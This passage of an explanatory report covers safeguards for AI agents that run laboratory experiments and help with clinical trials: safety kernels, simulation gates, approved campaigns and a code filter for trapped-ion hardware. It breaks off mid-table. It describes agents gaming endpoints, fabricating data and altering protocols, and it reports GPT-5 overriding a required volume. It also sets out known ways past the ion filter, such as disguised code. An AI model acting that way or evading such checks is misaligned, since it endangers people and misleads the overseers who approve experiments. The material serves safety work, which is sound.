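# Safeguards when AI agents design and run clinical and laboratory experiments

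## What do AI agents do in laboratories and clinical trials today?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans steps and carries them out through software tools or instruments. In laboratories, agents now choose experiments, write the code that moves pipettes and robotic arms, and interpret the readings. In clinical trials, which test treatments in people, agents can draft the study plan, search health records for suitable patients and prepare data for analysis. Both settings had safety rules long before agents came into use, and most of those rules assume that a trained person is present at each step and notices when something looks wrong.

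Machines ran experiments well before language models existed. According to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. In the 2000s, a robot named Adam chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, then used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and used each batch of results to choose the next. King considers Eve the precursor of the self-driving laboratory, which joins automated equipment to software that picks the next experiment based on earlier results. In 2023, Coscientist combined language models with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks.

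Language models made AI agents more general. Adam could reason about yeast because its makers had written the relevant biology into formal logic, whereas a language model starts with a rough knowledge of most of biology and can read an instrument's manual.

### The laboratory cycle

A protocol is the written plan of an experiment, fixed before it starts, that specifies the samples, treatments and measurements. A self-driving laboratory produces a series of many small protocols, because each result shapes the next plan.

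The cycle begins when the agent picks conditions to try, drawing on its training, papers it retrieves or earlier results. A person normally supplies the goal, such as the highest yield or the lowest cost. A heater can't act on an instruction like "incubate the sample", so software has to specify the instrument, the position of the tube, the temperature and the number of minutes. The agent can write the code for this itself or fill in a form that ordinary software converts into commands.

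Robots do most of the execution, although an agent may make some choices, such as switching to another instrument when one is busy. The agent then turns the readings into a result, may exclude some that look faulty, and judges whether the experiment has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the agent chooses what to try next. King uses this feedback to define the category, so even robots with impressive hardware count as laboratory automation if they follow a fixed script.

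### Four degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements, and the amount of human checking differs greatly between them. Four degrees are enough for most purposes.

| Degree | In a laboratory | In a clinical trial | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes a protocol or instrument code | Writes a first version of a trial protocol | Edits the draft and decides whether to use any of it |
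| Recommending | Ranks the next experiments | Flags patients who seem eligible | Makes the choice |
| Acting after approval | Runs a plate of samples once a scientist releases it | Sends a query to a hospital once a data manager releases it | Reads the proposed action, then releases or refuses it |
| Acting within preset limits | Chooses reagents and volumes inside a fixed range | Sends visit reminders in agreed wording | Sets the limits, watches and steps in |

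The degree of autonomy applies to a single step, so one system can work at several degrees in the same afternoon. Some schemes grade whole laboratories instead. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?*, for example, describes six levels, inspired partly by those for self-driving cars. The boundaries between degrees are also less clear in practice than in a table. A draft becomes a recommendation, or something stronger, as soon as the person receiving it stops checking, and requiring approval provides no protection if the approver has two seconds to read each request.

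### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is a DNA and RNA laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents carries it through to a result. The agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress's *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026). *Nature* published the paper describing AutoDNA on 4 November 2026 (江, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, 2026).

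*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the project's preprint, describes six agents. A planner designs the procedure with help from three other agents, which search the literature, track reagent stocks and propose explanations for disappointing results. A programming agent writes the instrument code. An execution agent schedules and runs that code, then reports to the planner, which decides whether another round is worthwhile.

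Working from the manuals, the programming agent reduces each instrument to a few "atomic services" with plain-language descriptions, so it never handles motors or voltages directly. For a thermal cycler, a device that heats and cools samples, the services include "set temperature" and "start". When Wu and colleagues removed this layer of services, the agent produced only pseudocode that no instrument could run. With the layer, it wrote working code, added an unrequested step to close the tubes during heating, and caught a missing transfer in its own program that would have left the instruments heating and measuring empty wells.

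AutoDNA also runs generated code in a simulation before the hardware moves. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks positions and settings. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, describes one error the simulation caught, in which the code tried to read a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the reader.

The demonstrations range from a simple diagnostic test to a week-long production run. In the diagnostic test, the user defined a positive result as fluorescence above 3,000, and AutoDNA's readings agreed with those from the same samples processed by hand. In a harder task, the user asked the agents to improve a method that uses enzymes to build DNA one letter at a time, prioritising yield over speed. Over successive rounds, the agents changed the washing solution and several concentrations, raising the yield per added letter from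 93 to 98 per cent. They then tried a shorter reaction, but the yield slipped and the planner stopped.

Small differences in yield matter in this chemistry because losses compound with each letter. At 97.7 per cent per letter, a strand of eight letters comes out complete about 83 per cent of the time (0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83). Wu and colleagues compare their yield with the best that human experts had published. That comparison is fair for the yield per letter, but their test sequence was only eight letters long and used just two of the four bases.

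In the longest demonstration, the researchers asked AutoDNA to store a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. The system encoded the text, synthesised 78 short strands, sequenced them and recovered the original exactly. The run took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, each a single call to an atomic service (the older preprint gives 162.9 hours and 9,365 operations). The system averaged almost one operation a minute for more than eight days. No one could have carefully approved each operation, so a laboratory working at this pace has to rely on limits and checks that people set up beforehand.

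People still cleared waste and refilled reagents when the system prompted them, 网易科技 reported, and VnExpress wrote that they also supplied new buffers, new tubes and 108 extra pipette tips. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) adds that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner's main concern, however, is that AutoDNA screens code for errors but does not screen requests for misuse. Human help with equipment failures is common in this field. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams overnight at Berkeley's A-Lab, a materials laboratory. The human interpretation of results is more significant, because it is part of a loop that the preprint presents as closed.

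In one smaller demonstration, three users submitted requests at once, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The agents paused one of the two, rewrote its code to use a free thermal cycler, and resumed it. All three experiments finished in 304 minutes, compared with 473 if they had queued. The substitution was sensible, but no person had reviewed this change to a procedure already under way.

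### Ginkgo's laboratory and GPT-5

Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, gave its model much less freedom. Ginkgo's laboratory consists of carts, each carrying one instrument and the hardware to pass samples along a connecting track. The system can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment, Scientific American reported, and scientists can order experiments from it remotely.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected this laboratory to OpenAI's GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a standard test protein. They used cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery from broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, choosing the reagents and their amounts for each reaction. Ginkgo's staff wrote every program that drove the instruments.

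GPT-5's designs had to fit a schema, in effect a form with rules attached, before the machines could run them. The schema fixed the plate layout, the controls, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed. In the terms of the table above, GPT-5 acted within preset limits when it filled a plate. It was only recommending when it suggested new reagents in its notebook entries, since people decided which of them to buy. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reported that Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's co-founder, called her first sight of such an entry "the really wild moment".

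In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the published benchmark of $698. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose group set that benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Between rounds, people adjusted stock solutions that dispensed badly, switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. Midway through, they also gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the benchmark paper. Performance jumped in the next round. Smith and colleagues credit the changes together, and the study's design makes it impossible to separate their effects. The $422 figure comes from a follow-up test that the team ran by hand in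 small tubes, because reactions in tubes generally yield more than reactions in the robots' plates. When the team used one of the leading mixtures to make twelve other proteins, it could detect nine of them.

Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main rounds. In one, the model overrode the required volume of a base solution to fit in more reagents, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well on the plate contained only two sugars. The schema did not reject that plate because it could physically be run, even though it was scientifically pointless. The count of two covers only the flaws that people noticed after the plates had run. A slightly wrong concentration would be much harder to notice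 than a plate that produced no protein at all.

### The life of a clinical trial

AutoDNA also identified a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample, and a laboratory result like this can become trial data. A clinical trial may last years, its subjects are people, and researchers can't discard a mistake and start again as they can with a bad plate in the laboratory.

A clinical trial begins with a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it. The sponsor produces the protocol, which sets out who may take part, what treatment they receive and what the trial will measure. The most important measurement is the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the treatment works. Some endpoints matter to patients directly, such as survival or pain. A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood value, is a substitute for these outcomes and usually gives an answer sooner. Before anyone sees the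 results, a statistical analysis plan fixes how the statisticians will analyse the data. An agent can draft both documents, compare them with earlier trials and suggest changes, such as a looser entry rule that would let more patients join.

Next, an independent ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the plan. It reviews the protocol and the information that participants will receive, and it can demand changes or refuse approval. For a new medicine, the sponsor generally also needs clearance from the national regulator. An agent can assemble the application and draft replies to questions, but the committee and the regulator make the decisions.

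At each hospital or clinic that enrols patients, an investigator is responsible for the trial, and the investigator's team finds eligible patients, explains the study and obtains their consent. Checking records against a long list of entry rules is slow work, and agents are well suited to it. But if an agent misses a line about kidney disease, the trial could enrol someone whom the treatment would injure.

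During treatment, participants take the medicine or a comparator, often without knowing which, and return for visits. An agent can schedule those visits, send reminders, answer routine questions and pass reported symptoms to staff. Similar-looking software might also advise on doses, which is a far more serious task.

During the trial, staff write down what they observe, and everyone later checks against these first records, called the source data. Agents can copy values from health records into the trial database, sort side effects into standard categories, query missing or odd entries and draft safety reports. Once the data are complete, the sponsor locks the database and statisticians carry out the analysis plan. An agent may write the code, tables and first draft of the report. The sponsor then submits the evidence to the regulator, which decides whether doctors may use the medicine.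 An agent can compile the documents for this submission and check that the numbers agree across thousands of pages.

When an agent takes over a task in a trial, such as screening 5,000 records overnight, the same people and organisations remain responsible, and the agent counts as a tool that someone chose to use. The sponsor is responsible for the whole trial, including work it hands to contractors. The investigator is responsible for how the trial is run at the site and for the participants there. The ethics committee protects participants' rights and welfare, and the regulator can inspect a trial, halt it or reject its evidence. Good clinical practice, the international standard for trials, assigns most of these duties to people and organisations.

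### Six kinds of failure

Once agents take on these steps, things can go wrong in six main ways:

- An agent can cause an accident by sending a command that damages equipment, releases a hazardous substance or injures someone nearby.
- It can alter a protocol, so that the experiment that runs differs from the one that people approved.
- It can game an endpoint, improving the number that defines success without producing the effect that the number was meant to capture.
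- It can fabricate data by presenting as observed a result that nobody and nothing observed, with or without any intent to deceive.
- It can harm trial participants through a wrong eligibility call, a missed symptom, bad advice or a leak of private information.
- It can help someone misuse biology, by supplying knowledge or laboratory skill that the person would otherwise lack.

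## What keeps a laboratory agent from causing accidents?

Operational safety means preventing damage and injury while an experiment runs. People provide much of it without noticing. A technician who reads "add 5 millilitres of water to the trough" sees that the trough is nearly full and asks whether someone has made a mistake. A pump would add the water anyway, so when an agent writes the instruction and a machine carries it out, software has to make that check.

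Suppose a trough can hold 15 millilitres and already contains 12 millilitres of coloured water, and an agent tells a pump to add 5 more. The command names a real pump and trough, uses the right unit and runs without an error message, but 2 millilitres spill onto the machine's deck. Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SDL*, call this the "syntax-to-safety gap": a command can follow every rule of its language and still do something dangerous when hardware executes it. Ginkgo's team ran into a mild version when GPT-5 overfilled a plate of wells. The danger arises because the command leaves out how full the trough already is. A more capable model might think to ask, but if nobody has recorded the volume, it has to guess.

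*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that a journal later published as *Risks of AI scientists*, traces errors to different parts of an agent. The language model can produce fluent but false statements. The planning part may overlook dangers that build up over many steps, or keep retrying a step that will never work. The part that operates tools may pick the wrong one with nobody supervising, and the agent's stored knowledge may lack the safety rules of a specialist field. The paper proposes, but does not test, safeguards at three points: the user (training, licences and audits of usage logs), the agent's own judgement, and the tools and feedback through which it acts.

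Most of the safeguards below limit what an agent is permitted to do, which is separate from what it is capable of doing. A mediocre agent with full control of a heater might start a fire, but a brilliant one that can only read the heater's thermometer cannot. An agent's abilities depend on its model and change whenever the laboratory switches to a new one. The laboratory sets the agent's permissions itself, and can write them down, check them and withdraw them without understanding how the model works.

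### Operating limits that a machine can check

Zhang and colleagues begin with the operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars, where it covers the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a laboratory, they describe the current situation as a list of numbers, x, containing every relevant temperature, pressure, position and volume. The domain is the set of situations that satisfy all m constraints:

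C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Each constraint cᵢ stands for one requirement, such as a maximum pressure, a space the robot arm must stay out of, or a pair of chemicals that must never come into contact.

For the trough, the constraint is c(V) = V − 15, where V is the volume in millilitres. Its value is −3 now and would rise to 2 after the command, so the software refuses. Capping each dispense at 10 millilitres would not prevent the overflow, because the 5-millilitre command would still pass, as would five commands of 1 millilitre each. The limit has to apply to the volume the trough would hold after the command. A careful laboratory would also set it below the brim, at perhaps 14 millilitres, because pumps are imprecise.

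*Safe-SDL* assigns these checks to a "safety kernel", a small piece of trusted software that sits between the planner and the machines and makes the final decision on every action. Because the kernel is small, engineers can prove mathematically that it obeys its specification, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. But the proof covers only the limits that someone thought to write. Ginkgo's team, for instance, added its rule against overfilling only after the problem had come up.

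### Simulation before anything moves

Checking the trough's future volume requires a prediction, which gets harder when a program contains loops or several instruments work at once. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a procedure called CRUTD, modelled on database transactions, in which a bank transfer either completes fully or doesn't happen at all. Its steps are:

- Create: the planner submits a request, and the system logs it.
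- Read: the system locks the equipment involved and records what the sensors show.
- Undergo: a simulation plays through the whole change, because a process can pass through a dangerous state on its way to a safe one.
- Test: the safety kernel compares the simulated path with the limits.
- Do: the hardware acts while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.

A confirmation step then compares the result with the plan, and a failure at any stage aborts the operation. In the trough example, the lock stops a second agent from adding water in the meantime, the simulation gives 17 millilitres, and the test fails before the pump starts. The comparison with databases is limited because pouring water, unlike a bank transfer, can't be reversed by the system that did it.

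Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a chemical reaction. The planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, the simulation predicts a jump to 300°C, and the kernel rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. They describe this as a documented intervention but give no reactor readings and leave deployment results to later versions of the paper, so it is safer to treat the case as a worked example.

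*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a gate of this kind that Google researchers have built and run on a real robot. VERID keeps a "digital twin", a continuously updated software record of every plate, well, lid and pipette tip. Before a block of commands reaches the robot, VERID copies the record and runs the commands on the copy. It rejects them if a well would overflow, a source would run dry or a lid would be in the way, and it checks again when the commands are sent. The record also carries over from one program to the next. That would matter for the trough, because a simulator that starts afresh each time might treat the trough as empty and approve the extra 5 millilitres.

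In one run, the agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which span 63.0 millimetres, and took its samples in two passes of four. Few people reading the code would have spotted a mismatch of less than a millimetre. AutoDNA's simulator does a similar job.

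### Limits that hold while the machine runs

Real equipment may behave differently from the simulation used to check a command. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, a rule from control theory that adjusts commands while the machine is moving.

The rule uses a number h(x) that is positive in safe situations and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For the trough, h = 15 − V, the space left. The equipment's state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what happens without intervention, u is the control setting, such as a pump's speed, and g describes its effect. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one permitted setting u satisfies

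L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is a steadily increasing function that equals zero when h does. The safety margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the controller always satisfies the condition, a system that starts in the safe region stays there.

A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a constant. The trough's volume changes only when the pump runs, so the condition becomes u ≤ γ(15 − V). With γ at 0.1 per second, the pump may deliver up to 0.3 millilitres a second when the trough holds 12 millilitres, 0.1 when it holds 14, and nothing at 15. If the agent requests 0.5 when the trough holds 12 millilitres, the controller chooses the permitted setting closest to the request (minimising ‖u − u_AI‖²). The pump starts at 0.3 and slows as the trough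 fills, and after ten seconds the trough holds about 13.9 millilitres.

Trimming the command keeps the deck dry but changes the experiment, because the trough receives less than the intended 5 millilitres. If the controller doesn't report the change, the agent will calculate every later concentration from the wrong volume. When the exact amount matters, it is better for the controller to refuse the command.

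Zhang and colleagues place this controller on dedicated hardware next to the instruments, where a fault in the planning software can't switch it off.

### Approval, pause and stop

AutoDNA works too fast for people to approve every command, but they can approve a campaign: a goal, a list of samples, a method and a ceiling on what the agent may use. An approver is unlikely to catch the trough error by reading, because "add 5 millilitres" looks fine, but can notice a missing or badly chosen limit, such as a trough listed at 150 millilitres instead of 15. Approval is most useful as a check on the limits that software will apply to every command.

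*Safe-SDL* also proposes increasing a laboratory's autonomy gradually. The laboratory would begin autonomous work within fixed limits after, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident, and would automatically return to a lower level of autonomy when something goes wrong. The principle is sensible, but hundreds of operations may be too few. After 300 without an incident, the true incident rate could still be about 1 per cent (the usual 95 per cent upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). If an operation is a single hardware call, that rate would mean about 114 incidents in AutoDNA's longest run.

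A pause holds the next command, and a stop ends the run. If the stop button only blocks new commands, a pump that has already been told to dispense 5 millilitres of water will finish doing so, even if the water is spilling. The button therefore has to stop the pump itself. Cutting all power can be worse, because some reactions are safe only while they are being cooled or stirred. Other processes happen too fast for a person to react. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

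### An agent that works inside an approved campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported a test of these ideas on a working LC-MS, an instrument that separates a mixture by liquid chromatography and then identifies the components by mass spectrometry. They had an agent decide which samples to measure and interpret the results.

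The agent drafted the terms of the campaign, and a researcher approved them once. The terms fixed the goal, the method, the eligible wells, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. After that, the agent could act without asking again, within these bounds:

| The agent could | The agent could not |
|---|---|
| Draft a campaign and its limits | Approve the campaign |
| Choose which approved well to measure next | Run an unregistered sample or a well outside the approved set |
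| Submit measurements and repeat failed ones | Exceed the injection budget or bypass another user's claim on the instrument |
| Analyse data and record results | Delete records or alter the history of its own actions |
| Read its project's records | Open projects that its owner had no right to see |

Ordinary software enforced the items in the right-hand column, running partly on the laboratory's server and partly on the computer attached to the instrument. Researchers could also switch off the agent's permission to act, cancel its current turn or press an emergency stop.

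The goal was to find the best oxidant for turning a simple starting material into an azo dye. The agent proposed the screen, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the plate by hand. The 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent then chose the order of measurement, flagged failed samples and ranked the oxidants. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

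The software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Three were identical repeats of an earlier request, the endless retrying that Tang and colleagues warn about. Three concerned wells already in the queue, two conflicted with another session on the instrument, two tried to set up a campaign that already existed, and one came when the queue was full. In the remaining case, the agent tried to start an injection before a researcher had enabled it to act. After the refusal, it posted the request in the project's chat for a person to review. This was the only refusal that concerned the agent's authority. The others mostly dealt with duplicates and scheduling, and no request hit the limits on method or budget.

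The main weakness was that a person could change the injection limit without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record. The agent couldn't have made this change, but a limit offers less protection if people routinely edit it by hand instead of approving it again.

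Usable data came from 26 of the 28 wells. The best potassium permanganate well gave the strongest signal from the dye, and the best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave between 6.8 and 8.2 per cent as much. To check the ranking, the team measured the same chromatograms with the instrument maker's software. Permanganate again ranked first, and the other three gave 7.4 to 8.2 per cent as much signal. The uncertainty was about 13 per cent of each value, too large to rank those three by either analysis. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, which also matched a sample that the team synthesised separately. These checks support the agent's reading of the data, but they don't show whether the reactions would repeat, because the plate had only one well per condition.

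The agent had measured every well in the physical campaign, so the results couldn't show how good it was at choosing between them. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the data in 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. A simulated instrument released the stored file for a well only when the agent selected it. No campaign found the best well with one or two injections, two out of three found it with four, and all found it with eight or more. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and the team didn't compare the agent with standard optimisation methods. A limit meant for safety can also change how an agent searches, since in the one campaign with enough budget for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best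 one only at its 21st injection.

Nobody used the stop controls during the physical campaign, so it didn't test them. The emergency stop is designed to block further submissions but let an injection already under way finish. That is reasonable for this instrument, but the same design on the trough's pump would let the water spill. Liu and colleagues also note that their checks don't assess chemical hazards. The software would let the agent measure a sample with an approved method even if the chemistry behind it was dangerous.

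### A gate for code that the agent writes itself

The Toronto agent chose from a short menu of actions. Agents that write their own control code are harder to contain, because a program can combine instruments in ways that nobody listed in advance. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built a safety gate for such code at Duke University and the University of Maryland. Their laboratories trap ions (charged atoms) in electric fields and use lasers to cool and measure them. A bad command could send too much power into equipment that is expensive to replace.

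Every action the agent takes must pass through a filter, which requires a token. Each token permits one call with exactly specified contents and expires on use. To get a token for a new script, the agent submits the code for two automatic checks. The filter first scans the text for forbidden kinds of command. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, lists every operation the hardware would perform, and compares each with the limits for that device. If any value is above a limit, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no limits on file, the filter refuses it and refers the matter to a person. Operators issue tokens by hand for the most sensitive actions. No language model takes part in the filter's decisions, so persuasive text cannot change them.

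The team gave the agent no access to some equipment. The filter blocks any script that operates the device that releases oxygen into the apparatus. The oven that supplies atoms isn't connected to the agent, which is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the filter working.

Within these bounds, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the programs for a five-stage calibration from short instructions. It also helped cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, which extended the ion's signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds. The operators had to step in repeatedly during the noise cancellation. Wang and colleagues found that the agent knew the relevant physics but didn't notice when its approach had stopped working.

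They then attacked their own filter on the Maryland control hardware, with no ions in the trap, using 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the set. It also rejected every straightforward attempt to exceed a limit, including those that did so gradually over many repeated steps. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, reports that the filter blocked every unsafe request, but that figure excludes the successful evasions, which the team counts separately as known gaps.

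The filter has several gaps. Disguised code can get past the text scan, and the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. Some code that the agent writes can also run before review, which the team has allowed for efficiency but plans to stop. The simulator assumes that the light detector always reads zero, so it follows only one path through a program that reacts to measurements. The team therefore excludes such programs from automatic approval, which rules out some useful experiments. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text. The results are strong for that purpose, but they may not hold for an agent that tries to get around the filter.

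Operators also have to set the right limits. Several laser channels feeding one beam can each stay within their own limit but together deliver too much power. The filter catches this only if someone has set a limit on the total. Three pumps filling one trough would raise the same problem.

### Can the model recognise a hazard itself?

All these layers would be needed less if the model noticed dangers on its own. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models that accept images as well as text. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink area with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and built 164 tasks around the scenes. The tasks range from a single grasp to work that takes the robot across the laboratory. Their four danger levels, which follow US workplace safety rules, range from harmless operations to ones that the model should refuse.

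Each model answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 1,439. In a more open-ended test, it had to list the unsafe things in the scene, name the hazards and write a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures from the open-ended test.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score | Plans matching the experts' (%) | High-risk tasks rated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.5 |
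| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 | 72.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 70.0 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (32b) | 74.1 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 50.0 |

Models that did well on multiple-choice questions didn't always produce safe plans. OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score in the main table but underestimated the danger in almost half of the high-risk tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on multiple choice, but their safety scores differed by nearly ten points. RoboBrain, a model built for robots, did no better than the general-purpose models.

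Laboratories should interpret these scores cautiously. The tested models are old by December 2026 standards, and the Toronto and Duke agents both ran on newer versions of Claude. GPT-5.2 earned the top safety score, but it also helped write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-4o judged part of the open test and was lenient. It gave its own plans 78.4 per cent for feasibility, although only 32.9 per cent matched the experts' plans. Most importantly, the benchmark measures a model's ability, while an accident also depends on what the model is permitted to do. No robot carried out the plans, and the test included no safeguard that could block a plan before it reached the bench, so a laboratory can't use a score of 53.7 to predict how often its robot will spill something.

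The models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and tended to miss transparent containers. Scores improved with sharper images and fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions. So a laboratory would do well to state its rules in the prompt, and it shouldn't rely on a camera and a language model to detect that a clear plastic trough is almost full.

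### What gets past the layers

The hardest failures to prevent involve chemistry or physics that none of the layers model. Suppose the trough contains vinegar and the agent adds a small amount of baking soda solution. The total is less than 15 millilitres, so a check that only adds up volumes approves the step, but the mixture foams over the rim. The trapped-ion filter has a similar limitation, because its simulator lists what the hardware will do but doesn't model how the atoms will respond.

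In one of Delley and colleagues' experiments with dye and water, the program had passed simulation, but dilution steps that should have passed on half of the dye passed on almost 70 per cent. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person watching video from the side saw that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells and some tips were pressing against the floor. In another experiment, seven tips that had stirred concentrated dye carried some of it along on their inner walls. This made the one clean tip look faulty until the agent swapped the tips around and found the cause. These errors led to bad data, but an unexpected concentration could be dangerous with reactive chemicals.

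Sensors fail too. If the trough's level gauge sticks at 12 millilitres, the control barrier function will keep allowing 0.3 millilitres a second, and the water will reach the brim after ten seconds. Even a working sensor may not detect an important difference. Zhang and colleagues describe a synthesis in which the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish an unwanted by-product from the intended compound because both had the same mass, so the system carried on with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

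Several layers can fail because of the same mistake. Suppose the laboratory's records show 8 millilitres in the trough when it holds 12, and the agent issues a command to add 5. The limit check predicts a total of 13 millilitres and approves the command, the simulation gives the same result, and the person reviewing the plan also sees 13. Three checks that each miss one error in ten for unrelated reasons would together miss only one in a thousand, but they add little protection over a single check when all three use the same wrong number.

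A scale under the trough would help because it measures the water directly and doesn't depend on the records. Some protections need no information. Pressure vessels have discs that burst before the vessel does, whatever the control software is doing, and a tray under the trough would likewise catch the water.

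## Who decides what the experiment is, and how is the protocol kept intact?

An agent can stay within every operating limit and still run a different experiment from the one people approved. In the Toronto laboratory, software restricted the agent to one method and a fixed set of wells, so it had little opportunity to deviate. Deviation is far easier in a clinical trial, because the protocol can exceed a hundred pages and many people and programs each carry out part of it.

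A trial protocol fixes at least seven things. For an imaginary 12-week trial of a new pain medicine, they might be:

- Question: does the medicine reduce chronic back pain more than a placebo does?
- Population: adults with healthy kidneys who have had back pain for at least six months.
- Intervention: one tablet, twice a day.
- Comparison: an identical-looking placebo, with a computer deciding at random who gets which.
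- Endpoint: the average of the daily pain scores, from 0 to 10, in the last week.
- Sample size: 98 people per group.
- Stopping rules: an independent committee looks at the results halfway and can end the trial early for harm or overwhelming benefit.

The sample size depends on the other choices. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With σ = 2.5 and δ = 1 point, each group needs about 98 people.

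Researchers fix the protocol before the data arrive because anyone who has seen the results can unintentionally make choices that favour the medicine. One such choice is when to stop the trial. If the medicine does nothing and the team tests it once at the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false success is 5 per cent. If the team tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. An agent could easily run the test after every patient, which would raise the chance further.

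People can't fix every small protocol in a self-driving laboratory in advance, but they can still fix the goal, the measurement used to judge success and the samples held back for a final test.

### Drafting the design

In *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (2025), Jin, Ong and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the title, summary and treatment of 20 late-stage trials and asked it for the rest of the design. Two clinical experts compared its answers with the real designs and found 72 per cent agreement overall. Agreement was 93 per cent for the treatment groups and 88 per cent for participants' age and sex, but only 55 per cent for eligibility criteria and 53 per cent for outcome measures.

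The 93 per cent means little, since the prompt already named the treatment. The eligibility score is more seriously flawed because it counts only the criteria that the model listed, so a draft of the pain trial that failed to exclude people with kidney disease would not score any lower. The model is also about three years old.

Newer models have trouble with a more specialised choice, the statistical design of early cancer trials that search for the right dose. In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, to pick the design for 617 such trials. The reference answers come from a decision tree that reflects current expert practice, because past trials are poor examples to copy. Most older trials looked for the highest dose that patients could tolerate, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now wants trials to look for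 the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. One class of design dominates the set, so the second column of results gives every class equal weight.

| What the models received | Correct (%) | Correct, classes weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the trial | 43.6 | 22.5 |
| Basic facts and protocol details | 61.4 | 30.7 |
| The same, plus factors that take expert judgement to infer | 80.6 | 53.1 |
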